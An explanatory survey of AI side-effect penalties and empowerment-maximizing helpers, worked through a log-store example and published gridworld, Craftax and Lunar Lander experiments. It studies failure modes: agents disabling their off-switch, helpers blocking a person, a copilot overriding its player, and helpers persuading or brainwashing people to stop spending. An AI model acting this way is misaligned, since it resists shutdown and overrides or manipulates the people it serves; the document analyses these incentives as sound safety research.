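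The simplest penalty is *unreachability*, 1 − R(current state; baseline), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Relative reachability takes every state into account:

penalty = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current state; y), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues add up the losses, and this average is their total divided by the number of states. Because the max counts only losses, a state that has become easier to reach can't make up for one that has become harder to reach, whereas in empowerment it can. The designer chooses a weight β, and at each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the penalty.

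Researchers mostly use one of three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the state in which the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it.

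### What a log costs

Suppose a robot looks after the store of three logs and nobody else touches it. Burning a log puts one of the store's four possible states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.25. Burning the second and third logs adds another 0.25 each, whichever of the three baselines is used.

| Log burned | Fall in empowerment (bits) | Relative reachability | Unreachability of the starting state |
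|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.415 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.585 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Relative reachability counts the states lost, and using a log removes one. Empowerment takes a logarithm, so the loss depends on the proportion of the remaining states that using a log removes. The two measures differ more when the store is bigger. With 100 logs, using any one of them adds about 0.01 to the relative reachability penalty, while using the first lowers empowerment by about 0.014 bits and using the last lowers it by a whole bit. A robot under the reachability penalty therefore has no more reason to save the last log than any other.

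The penalty is constant only because the store is so simple. If the robot can also carve logs into bowls and spoons, burning three logs reduces the reachable states from 20 to 10, then 4, then 1. The penalties are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, while the losses of empowerment are 1, 1.32 and 2 bits. Relative reachability now penalizes the first log most, and empowerment falls most with the last. Carving the first log into a bowl also has a penalty of 0.5, so relative reachability doesn't distinguish consumption from buying something durable either.

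Discounting alone doesn't change the price of the first log in the simple store. Burning it puts the three-log state out of reach and brings the other three states a step closer, but gains don't count. They do count in *attainable utility preservation*, the method that Turner and colleagues proposed. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

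penalty = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

Qᵢ is the discounted reward the agent could collect from then on if it pursued goal i. Relative reachability is a special case in which each goal is to reach one state and only decreases in reachability count. With absolute differences and γ = 0.9, the three stock levels that come closer add 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Averaged over all four stock levels, the penalty for the first log is then 1.271 / 4, or about 0.318.

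The penalty also depends on which goals are in the set. If the only goal is a full store, the penalty for burning the log is 1. If the only goal is an empty store, it is 0.081, because burning the log makes progress towards that goal. If no goal involves logs, there is no penalty. Turner and colleagues drew their goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. They penalize gains in ability as well as losses because staying on makes almost every goal easier to achieve, and an agent about to be switched off could otherwise disable the switch without penalty.

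If the robot can gather logs from a forest, up to a limit of three, every state stays reachable, so burning a log incurs no penalty without discounting. At γ = 0.9, the three-log state is one step away after the robot burns a log, so its reachability is 0.9 instead of 1. Relative reachability then gives a penalty of 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, a tenth of the penalty without the forest.

### When the task uses something up

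Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette. A robot can deliver the box without breaking the vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. They want to penalize an effect only if the task doesn't require it, but their formula doesn't make that distinction. In their smallest model of the kitchen, with one state before the eggs are broken and one after, the total penalty for breaking them is 1 before it is multiplied by β. The robot therefore cooks if the reward for the omelette is greater than β. The penalty discourages consumption, but a large enough reward outweighs it. A strict rule against irreversible acts would forbid omelettes at any reward.

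Suppose the robot earns 1 point for lighting a fire and one log is enough. With the stepwise baseline, it burns the log if β is less than 4. A second log would add another 0.25β to the penalty and earn nothing. Under unreachability of the starting state, the second log adds no penalty, because the penalty is already at its maximum.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tested this weakness with coins that disappear when the agent collects them. Boxes stand between the agent and the coins, and the quickest route pushes the boxes into places they can't be moved from. One agent received a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. Collecting coins made that impossible, so the agent lost the bonus and had no reason to be careful with the boxes. In a world with two boxes, it caused two side effects per episode, as many as an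 agent with no bonus. An agent with a bonus for keeping many states reachable collected the coins and caused no side effects.

This depends on the designer rewarding every use of supplies they want. If the robot's reward covers only tidying the house, lighting a fire for a cold guest counts as a side effect, just like breaking the vase.

### When somebody else uses it up

With the starting-state baseline, the agent also gets a penalty when other people consume something. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small gridworld where a conveyor belt moves an object one cell to the right after each of the agent's actions. In the Sushi version, the object is a dish that a person eats when it reaches the end of the belt. In the Vase version, the object is a vase that falls off the end and breaks. The agent can push the object off the belt, which earns 50 points for the vase and nothing for the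 sushi. Each episode lasts 20 steps.

In a third world, Box, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the side. The agents learned by trial and error, with the penalties calculated from full knowledge of the world.

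The team compared relative reachability (without discounting) with two simpler penalties. The distance penalty adds up how far the agent and the object are from their baseline positions. The reset penalty measures how unreachable the starting state is, so the starting state is its only baseline.

| Penalty | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
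| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Takes the dish |
| Distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Takes the dish |
| Reset | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Takes the dish |

All three agents with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can't reach any state that contains the sushi, so it receives a penalty even though it did nothing. The inaction baseline instead compares the current state with a world in which the agent never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting them eat it.

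The reset result did not hold up in later work. The blog summary *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains that the starting state in Sushi is never reachable, so the unreachability penalty is always at its maximum and interfering doesn't reduce it. In the 2020 experiments, an agent with the equivalent bonus left the dish alone. This isn't a reason to prefer the measure, because a penalty that is the same whatever the agent does can't prevent damage either.

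In the log store, suppose the person burns one log per step while a robot stands by. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot's penalty is 0.25 after the first log, 0.5 after the second, and 0.75 at every step once the third is burned. The robot could avoid these penalties by taking the logs away at the start, if it could put them back later. With the inaction baseline, the comparison store also goes from two logs to one to none, so the robot gets no penalty for letting the person burn them.

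Taking the logs away incurs no penalty either, because every state reachable from an empty store is also reachable from a full one. So relative reachability with an inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere but doesn't discourage interference. In a small fraction of the Sushi episodes, the agent accidentally pushed the dish off the belt and then had no reason to put it back. A penalty on absolute differences in reachability would discourage interference. If the person would have burned all three logs by now and the robot has kept them, three of the four states differ in reachability, so the penalty is 0.75.

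When the robot burns a log, the inaction baseline still contains that log, so the robot is penalized 0.25. The penalty is the same if the logs are on a shelf that only the robot can reach and it hands one down for the person to burn, because the log would still be on the shelf if the robot had done nothing. A household robot with this penalty is therefore penalized for everything people use up with its help, and only for that. This is a serious limitation, because most of what people ask a helper to do involves using something.

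The opposite error occurs when doing nothing would be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent is driving a car, inaction leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The baseline describes what happens by default, which may be bad. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact from a standard for judging performance.

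### Undoing and delayed effects

The inaction baseline can also lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes what it has just achieved. In the Vase world, where the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, the agent with the distance penalty took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and put the vase back, because it was penalized at every step while the vase was intact. Relative reachability without discounting avoided this, since a state with a broken vase is still reachable from one with an intact vase. With discounting, the broken-vase state is slightly further away, and the agent's penalty is β(1 − γ) per step if it is based on the total loss of reachability instead of the average. The agent scores higher by breaking the vase if these penalties add up to more than it loses by making the extra move. At γ = 0.9, with β = 1 and a loss of 1 per move, this happens if more than ten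 steps remain.

Turner and colleagues tested the choices separately in five gridworlds. In two of them, an ordinary reward-seeking agent caused damage that every variant in the table below avoided. The other three test whether the agent interferes with a moving pallet, whether it puts a rescued vase back on the belt, and whether it disables its own off-switch.

| Penalty | Baseline | What counts | Leaves the pallet alone | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the off-switch alone |
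|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Gains and losses | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Gains and losses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability (discounted) | Inaction | Losses only | Yes | No | No |

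The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once. A robot that burns one log with ten steps to go receives a single penalty of 0.25. Under the inaction baseline, it receives that penalty at each of the ten steps, for a total of 2.5. If the fire is worth the same whenever it is lit, the robot with the inaction baseline should wait until the last step to light it.

The stepwise baseline has its own problem with consumption that continues by itself. Suppose the robot lights a stove that burns a log at every step until someone shuts it. After the first step, another log would burn even if the robot did nothing, so the robot isn't penalized for the rest. Turner and colleagues deal with delayed effects by projecting both alternatives several steps ahead, so the robot would be penalized for all the logs burned in those steps when it lit the stove. But it would then gain nothing by shutting the stove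 early. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem with a robot that leaves the front door open on its way to a shop, after which the wind knocks over a vase. They recommend comparing with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing since the start, which gives it a reason to close the door, and writing the task reward so that the robot gains nothing by undoing the task.

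### Filtering future tasks

The bonus in the coin experiment is based on the idea that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else. The agent assumes that its next task will be to reach a state drawn at random from all possible states, and receives a bonus for how quickly it could get there. By itself, this bonus again gives the agent a reason to interfere. By Krakovna and colleagues' definition, an interference incentive exists if, with the task reward set to zero, the agent could collect more of the bonus by departing from the default course of action.

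Their smallest example has two states, which can be pictured as a log that is either whole or burned. The log will burn unless the agent prevents it. The agent should save it unless a future task that needs the log burned is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as one that needs it whole. At γ = 0.9, that is ten times.

The proposed solution is a filter that gives the robot credit for reaching a goal only when an imaginary second agent, starting from the baseline state, has reached it too. Suppose the person would have burned one of the three logs by now. Without the filter, at γ = 0.9, keeping all three logs scores 0.86 on average over the four possible goals and letting the person burn one scores 0.68, so the robot should interfere. With the filter, the three-log goal earns nothing, because the second agent starts with two logs and can't reach it. Keeping all three logs now scores 0.61, while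 letting the person burn one still scores 0.68.

In deterministic worlds, the filtered bonus creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability, and the team proved that it never rewards interference. In the Sushi world, the agent interfered once per episode without the filter and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, as larger worlds would require, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it.

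The proof doesn't extend to worlds where events are random. If there is a 10% chance that a person will break a vase, the agent should accept the breakage when the person causes it and otherwise avoid breaking the vase itself. To do that, it would have to know which case it was in, and the team saw no clear way to arrange this outside a simulation. The same problem arises when a person may or may not decide to light a fire tonight.

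More recent work has mostly kept these designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because a starting-state baseline would penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. Neither change affects whether the agent is penalized when a person uses something up. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. The Sushi results are therefore good evidence about the incentives each formula creates, but little evidence about how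 a robot would behave in a real kitchen.

### Empowerment has no baseline

A helper that maximizes a person's empowerment doesn't compare the result with what would have happened anyway. Burning a log lowers the score by the same amount whether the person or the helper does it. Krakovna and colleagues expected that an agent maximizing empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but would also try to prevent irreversible events such as the sushi being eaten. They meant an agent maximizing its own empowerment, but the reasoning applies equally to a helper, because the person can't get the sushi back either.

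Penalizing any reduction in empowerment relative to an inaction baseline would miss some damage, since empowerment ignores which states are reachable. If the agent replaced the dish on the belt with a vase, the score could stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest counting only states that are also reachable from the baseline. If the person would have burned all the logs, the only such state is the empty store, so saving the logs would add nothing to the score. This works in worlds without chance, but they saw no easy way to extend it to worlds where a state is reachable only with some probability.

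*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) considers an extreme case in which a helper without a baseline can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person's power, a measure related to empowerment, is some x greater than 1 while they are awake and exactly 1 in a coma, where staying alive is the only goal left. Having the pill raises their power slightly above x, because going into a coma is one more option. Taking it permanently reduces their power to 1. A helper that realistically values the person's future power therefore hands over the pill only if it expects that they will most probably not take it.

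## What would a helper that maximizes a person's empowerment do about that person's spending?

A helper that maximizes a person's empowerment usually scores lower when that person uses something up. The helper could stop the person, replace what they use or talk them out of using it. A small game in the log store shows how these responses compare.

### Four policies for three logs

The person has three logs and likes a fire, so they burn one log per step until none are left. The person and the helper act at the same time. The horizon is three steps and rolls forward. The helper's score is the sum of the person's empowerment in the starting state and after each of the next three steps. There is no general reward and no discounting.

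The designer has to decide whether the calculation of the person's empowerment includes the helper's own behavior. The table gives the score both ways.

| Helper's policy | Logs in the four states | Score without the helper's behavior | Score with the helper's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4.585 | 4.585 |
| Block the fireplace at every step | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Gather one log at every step | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 8 | 8 |
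| Persuade the person not to burn logs | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 8 | 8 |

If the helper does nothing, the four states score 2, 1.585, 1 and 0 bits.

If the helper blocks the fireplace, the person can't burn anything and the store stays full. A calculation that ignores the blocking still counts four possible end states, from three logs down to none, and so gives 2 bits of empowerment in each state. Once the calculation includes the blocking, every sequence of actions ends with three logs, so empowerment is zero in each state.

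Gathering logs requires a forest. The helper adds one log at every step whatever the person does, and the person burns one at every step. Three steps after any of the four states, the person could have three to six logs, depending on how many they choose to burn. That is again four end states, or 2 bits.

If the helper persuades the person, the fireplace stays open and the person no longer wants a fire. The person can still reach all four end states, whether or not they do, so each state scores 2 bits.

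The person gets three fires if the helper gathers wood and none if it persuades, but both policies score 8, so anything else in the helper's reward would break the tie. For example, if the general reward includes a small penalty for physical effort, the helper would persuade instead of gathering wood.

### Whether the calculation includes the helper

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include the helper in their definition. For each action a that the person might take in state s, they average over the helper's possible actions b, weighted by how often its policy π chooses them:

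p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b

Let p be the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the person does a and the helper does b. The person's empowerment is the capacity of the channel p. Under this definition, a fireplace that the helper always blocks is no better than a bricked-up one. Their version counts whole paths of states instead of end states, which changes the scores but not their order. Doing nothing scores 7.81, gathering and persuading each score 12, and permanent blocking scores 0.

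A designer might leave the helper out of the empowerment calculation to save work, since its policy keeps changing while it learns, but this would give the helper a reason to block the person. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* mentions an assistant that did block the agent it was helping during training, when its planning horizon was short.

Including the helper's behavior makes permanent blocking worthless, but a short delay can still raise the person's total empowerment. Suppose the helper blocks the fireplace for one step and then leaves it open. In the starting state, the person can burn logs in only two of the next three steps, which gives three possible end states, or 1.585 bits. After the blocked step, they still have three logs and three open steps ahead, which gives 2 bits. As they then burn a log at each step, the last two states give 1.585 bits and 1 bit. The total is 6.17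 bits, compared with 4.585 if the helper does nothing. Blocking the first two steps gives the same total, and no schedule of blocked and open steps gives a higher one.

A helper that recalculates at every step could therefore delay forever. After the blocked step, there are still three logs, so the calculation comes out the same and the helper blocks the fireplace again. Each time, it plans to stop within two steps. The person never gets a fire, and the helper's actual behavior scores zero. Making the helper stick to its first plan prevents this, although that plan still begins with a blocked step.

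Including the helper's behavior can also penalize a policy that serves the person well. Suppose the helper replaces each log the person burns before the step ends. The person has a fire at every step, but the store holds three logs after every step whatever the person does, so each state scores zero, the same as if the helper had blocked the fireplace. A helper that gathers a log at every step scores 8, even though the person burns the same three logs and ends up with the same full store. The two policies would differ only if the person didn't burn a log, in which case the store would grow under steady gathering but stay at three under replacement.

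Blocking can also raise a person's empowerment if it comes with enough new options of another kind. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four goals, seven switches and three steps. The helper can let either the goals or the switches respond to the person, but not both. If the switches respond, the person can flip one or do nothing at each step, which gives 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. If the goals respond, the person can reach one of the four at any of the three steps or never reach one, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A helper that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the switches.

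That comparison scores one state at a time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a deployed helper would combine the scores of the states it visits, which can change how policies compare. In the log game, the person's habits matter because the scores are combined. If only the starting state counted, doing nothing, gathering and persuading would all score 2 bits, and the helper would have no reason to discourage the person from lighting a fire.

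### Changing what the person wants

A correctly computed score is higher when options remain available and unused. Burning a log uses up an option, and blocking the fireplace takes it away. If there is no forest, persuasion is the only one of the four policies that scores 8 once the calculation includes the helper. Even if the person burns one log before being persuaded, the total is 2 + 3 × 1.585, or about 6.75, which is more than the best delay achieves. The advantage also grows with the length of the game. Over ten states, doing nothing still scores 4.585, because an empty store adds nothing, while immediate persuasion scores 20.

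Charlie Steiner made a more general version of this objection in 2022, in a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill, because each change in what someone wants alters what they will want next. Steiner saw a problem with endpoints that too many different starting values lead to, as many rivers lead to the ocean. An AI that only wants people to be powerful, Steiner argued, opposes their using the power, because using it may use it up. It would prefer to persuade people to want power as an end in itself, or rewrite them so that they do. A kind person, a sadist and a machine that wants only paperclips would then all end up with the same goal.

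Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, cited Steiner's comment in another comment. Byrnes expected such an AI to want people to accumulate resources without spending them, and to want people to have that desire themselves. Byrnes asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that gathers resources on Monday and hands them over on Tuesday from one that brainwashes the person on Monday to be hungrier for power, so that the person gathers more resources from Tuesday on. In the log game's simpler version of this comparison, the helper either gathers logs or talks the person out of burning them, and the formula gives both policies a value of 8.

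Cannell accepted part of the objection, agreeing with Byrnes that long-term aims favor saving and investing over spending. To correct for this, Cannell suggested tuning the AI's discount rate or using a learned model of human values for the short term. On brainwashing, Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth for them directly than to turn them into better earners.

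That answer works where wealth can grow, as it can beside the forest. It doesn't help if the supply is fixed, because then the helper can only change the person's spending. It also doesn't cover persuasion that takes almost no effort. The essay predicts that an AI would use "some clever words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment, and describes this as fairly easy.

Cannell also argued that the AI would have no incentive to change a person's long-term values, since power helps with almost any of them, though it might have an incentive to make the person more patient. In the log store, however, patience is enough to cause the problem. A person who values a fire as much as ever but will always wait one more step for it never burns the logs, even though they could at any time. Cannell agreed that, without some mechanism to preserve the person's identity, the AI would want people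 to sacrifice constantly for the long term.

The essay does limit how much the AI can change a person, because the AI has to recognize that person in the future to calculate their empowerment then. Steiner replied that the AI would work around this limit by looking for the most powerful future being that still counted as the same person, without considering whether the person would dislike the result. The log game supports Steiner, because someone who has only stopped lighting fires would pass any reasonable test of identity.

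Cannell's last defense was that an AI that truly seeks a person's empowerment also seeks to give them power over the AI. This is a good reply to the worry that the helper would block spending, because a person who controls the helper can order it away from the fireplace. It is a weaker reply to the worry that the helper would persuade the person not to spend, because a persuaded person doesn't want to give that order. The formula counts the power to overrule the helper as an option, in full, even if the person never uses it.

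People sometimes knowingly want fewer options. Stephen Zhao, the commenter who raised the submarine trip, also gave the example of environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree as a protest. Zhao argued that people want to be able to commit to a decision and its consequences, even if doing so reduces their empowerment. Another commenter, JenniferRM, asked about a harder case, someone who decides to end their life after 500 years. Cannell replied that an AI optimizing solely for the person's empowerment would never want them to give up, but that its wishes might no longer matter if it had already made them powerful enough. JenniferRM answered that if people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it, the design has failed. By the same logic, a person might have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it over any small reduction in empowerment, which in the log store would include lighting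 one fire.

### When the helper would leave spending alone

The helper's incentive to persuade depends on what it expects the person to do. The person's tastes don't change the score of any state, but they do affect which states occur. Suppose the helper wrongly believes that the person burns a log at random half the time. It would then expect doing nothing to score about 6.55, so persuasion would seem to gain 1.45 bits instead of 3.42. If it believed the person never burned logs, it would expect no gain from persuasion. In this game, a helper that better understands how much the person likes a fire has a stronger incentive to change that preference.

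The result also depends on what counts as something the person can do. Cannell observes that channel capacity, taken literally, credits people with absurd powers. For example, it counts the sequence of keystrokes that would give someone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, although nobody could work out what to type. Cannell would count only futures that are likely or possible under a realistic model of the agent. The choice between "likely" and "possible" determines whether the helper is rewarded for persuasion. If possible futures count, a persuaded person's options still count, because the person could easily burn a log. If only likely futures count, the score falls towards zero, because the person will probably keep all three logs. That would remove the reward for persuasion, but it would also make the score depend on the person's behavior, which the original definition avoids.

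A large store of logs removes the helper's incentive to object to burning them only while the store holds more logs than the horizon has steps, so a longer horizon gives the helper a reason to object sooner. Suppose the horizon is six steps, the helper gathers a log at every step and the calculation ignores its future gathering. If the person burns one log per step, the store stays at three and the total empowerment is again 8. If the helper also persuades them to stop, the store grows from three to six logs and the total is 9.71, so the helper would want the person to hoard even beside a forest.

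Including the future gathering removes this reason. With a new log arriving at every step, the person could burn up to six logs in six steps, whether they start with three logs or six. They can therefore reach seven end states, or 2.81 bits, from every state. The total is 11.23 bits whether or not they burn anything. So spending is harmless if the helper counts on continuing to provide a reliable supply.

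What the helper encourages also depends on whose empowerment it maximizes. Cannell suggested empowering humanity more broadly, but left open how to add up different people's scores. Suppose the helper sums the scores of the person and a neighbor whose store is empty. If the person gives the neighbor one of their three logs, their own score falls by 0.415 bits and the neighbor's rises by 1. This helper would therefore encourage the gift, which a helper that served only the person would discourage. The same applies to paying a coin to a shopkeeper who has few. Burning a log still lowers the total, because nobody has it afterwards.

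## What have experiments shown about hoarding and using up?

The log game is a theoretical calculation of what a perfect maximizer would do. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximize their own empowerment in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the Minecraft-like game Crafter. Agents can collect wood and stone, craft tools, plant saplings, eat, drink, sleep and fight enemies. The game has 22 achievements, such as making a wooden sword, but the agents received no reward for completing them.

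### One policy gathers and another spends

This game has too many end states to count, since the agent chooses among 17 actions at each step and observes 1,345 numbers. Ji and colleagues therefore estimated empowerment from *skills*. A skill is a way of behaving, labelled by a random list of 16 numbers. One policy carries out all the skills, and its behavior depends on the label it receives. A classifier (a program trained to sort cases) compares the agent's inventory at the start of the skill with its inventory at a later moment, and estimates which label the agent had. The later moment is random, with nearer times more likely, and is 20 steps ahead on average. The classifier can do this well only if different skills lead to different inventories. The number of bits of the label that it recovers is a lower bound on the agent's empowerment at the point where the skill began.

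A second policy, the potential policy, learns to reach good starting points for skills. Its reward in each state is the estimated empowerment there, averaged over eight random skills. In each episode, the potential policy acts for the first 100 steps. The program then draws a skill at random, and the skill policy acts for up to 900 more steps. The skill policy gets more reward when its skill is easy to identify and no reward for leaving options open.

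Estimated empowerment rose while the potential policy gathered materials and made things. Ji and colleagues describe this policy as accruing empowerment and the skills as spending it. In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to build a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy.

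The potential policy used some of its wood to build a table that allows further tools, instead of only piling wood up. This is investment, like making the saw in the log store. The later spending is weaker evidence because the potential policy did not choose it. The designers decided when to hand control to a policy with a different reward.

In a second environment in the same paper, there was nothing to invest in. A simulated gripper could push three blocks around a play area. The potential policy moved the gripper behind the blocks and kept it there, while the skills knocked the blocks about. This matches the corridor example, where the agent walks to the logs and burns none. However, the gripper would have used nothing up by moving a block, because the block would still be there to push again.

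In Craftax-Classic, the agents completed 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps of training, counting both phases of the episode. This figure comes from five training runs, each tested in 128 random worlds. The best figure Ji and colleagues found for earlier methods that explore without outside rewards was about 5.5, with the same amount of training. These results do not show that more empowerment means more achievements. One variant without a correction term in the skill policy's reward completed more than 9, but its scores no longer estimated empowerment.

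Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment over 12 features of the inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst. Had they included these, a skill that deliberately lowered the agent's health would have counted as a form of control. But leaving them out means a meal changes none of the 12 features. Eating can raise the score only by preventing a death that would end the agent's control over its inventory, and an agent that looks about 20 steps ahead has little reason to eat until that death is near. Planting a sapling removes it from the inventory, and the food that grows from it isn't added to it.

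The traces that show empowerment rising and then being used up come from one training run, with four skills per environment, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how consistently it occurs. The experiment supports the claim that empowerment maximizers gather and invest, but because its agent acts only for itself, it cannot show how an agent helping a person would treat that person's spending.

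### A world with food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, included energy in the state, so eating does change the state. Their world is a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent can have up to 30 units of energy and loses one at every step, even if it stays put. It gains 15 when it is at a source that has food. At zero energy it can no longer move, which counts as death. It can tell whether a source has food only by being there.

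They compared three objectives in this world:

- The *empowerment* agent maximizes its influence over what it will observe five steps later, including its own energy.
- The *active inference* agent favors states that match preferences set in advance, and places where its observations are reliable. Its only preference here is to avoid zero energy.
- The *maximum occupancy principle* rewards an agent for varied behavior, measured as the entropy of its future actions and states. In these simulations only the variety of its actions counted. A dead agent can do just one thing, so death ends the reward.

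An agent that always stays beside its food can have high empowerment because empowerment measures what it could do. The same agent scores low under the maximum occupancy principle, which measures what it does, because its behavior hardly varies.

The empowerment agent went to one food source and explored only the cells nearby. The active inference agent also settled at one source. The maximum occupancy agent reached both sources in 94% of episodes and made 13.3 trips between them per thousand steps. It wandered over most of the grid when its energy was above about 15 and headed for food when its energy was lower.

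The active inference agent lived longer when it stayed close to food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied how random the agent's actions were. With a lot of randomness it lived 539 steps on average, and with very little it lived 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of its time at a single source. The maximum occupancy agent, whose objective rewards varied behavior, lived about as long as one of the more random versions but ranged much more widely. The active inference version made only 3.8 trips between sources per thousand steps and spent 41% of its time standing on a source, compared with 26% for the maximum occupancy agent.

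It is hard to tell whether the empowerment agent's behavior came from its objective or its five-step horizon. The sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one cannot reach the other within five steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ruled out a ten-step horizon because it would have required too much computation, about 9.8 million action sequences per state instead of 3,125. The other two agents looked roughly 100 steps ahead, and an empowerment agent with the same horizon might have used both sources.

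In the basic version of the world, food appears and disappears regardless of where the agent is. A second version, called depletion at visit, was meant to include food that the agent uses up, so the chance that food disappears can be different while the agent is at the source. But with the values that the paper lists, food has a 20% chance of disappearing at each step whether or not the agent is there. Unless those values contain a misprint, the two versions are the same, which would explain why the agents behaved similarly in both.

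Food is also plentiful. An empty source has a 20% chance of refilling at each step, so an agent that waits there with full energy starves only if the food stays away for 30 steps, which has about a one in 800 chance of happening. This makes the food supply more like the forest than the closed store of logs. Eating is also upkeep here, because an agent that stops eating dies. The comparison shows that an empowerment agent stays close to its supply, but none of the agents had anything to consume for its own sake.

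### The copilot that would not land

In earlier experiments, Du and colleagues tested their helper on Lunar Lander as well as the grid with movable blocks. In Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft with three thrusters to a landing site between two flags. The helper was a copilot that could replace the player's inputs with its own. Part of its reward depended on landing at the site, but it could not see where the site was and had only the player's last 20 inputs as clues.

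The other part of the reward was a proxy for the player's empowerment. At each state, the program simulated 10 random trajectories and measured how widely the lander's final positions were spread. Du and colleagues tried weights c from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. They then recruited 20 people, who each played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that had no empowerment term. The players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment term and 17% without it.

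Raising the weight on empowerment made the copilot concentrate more on keeping the lander steady. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the player could not land at all. Landing is like burning a log in that the person gets what they want by giving up other futures. A lander in the air can go almost anywhere on the screen, and landing gives up those options. The copilot preserved the freedom of movement that the player wanted to use.

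The best weight of 0.001 applies only to this game, because it depends on the size of the landing reward and the units used to measure spread. The spread of final positions also differs from empowerment, since two distant outcomes can score higher than many outcomes close together. On the grid with blocks, the helper occasionally blocked the person's goal when it used spread, but never when it used empowerment calculated directly. But direct empowerment would also favor hovering if the lander could reach more states from the air than from the ground.

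The players did not clearly feel that the successful copilot gave them more control. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 4.7 for leaving them sufficient control over the lander and rated the other copilot 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. In their comments, players described steadier flight and less control over the side thrusters.

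The team has also noted that this kind of helper would be misled if the person's goal were inside a tunnel, because the person must lose empowerment to reach it. The five-step empowerment score is 5.93 bits on the open grid. It falls to 3.46 bits in the middle of a long tunnel one cell wide, where the person can reach 11 cells, and to 2.58 bits at a dead end, where they can reach 6. A helper that maximized this score would have a reason to keep the person out of the tunnel.

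### The blocked hallway

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, 2021) tested almost exactly this case by training a helper to maximize the *choice* of another agent, the leader. Choice is the variety of states the leader can reach in n steps while following its own policy. The helper can learn it by watching the leader, whereas calculating empowerment requires a simulator of the leader's world.

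In a grid world called Dead End, the leader had learned to fetch an apple at the end of a hallway and needed no help, so the helper could only stay out of the way or block it. With a short horizon and a discount factor of 0.7, the helper stood at the entrance to the hallway and kept the leader out, because cells inside the hallway offer little choice within a few steps. With a longer horizon and the same discount factor, the helper moved to a distant cell and let the leader pass.

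Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method in Dead End and in a second world where the leader could reach the apple only if the helper held a door open.

| Horizon of the Du method | Opens the door | Blocks the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | No | No |
| 3 steps | Yes | Yes |
| 12 steps | No | Yes |

None of the three horizons gave good behavior in both worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspected that the method's shortcut for estimating empowerment caused this, because it mixes in the helper's own options. They tested this method as a rival to their own and varied only its horizon, so other settings might have done better. Their own helper behaved well in both worlds with a long horizon and the higher discount factor.

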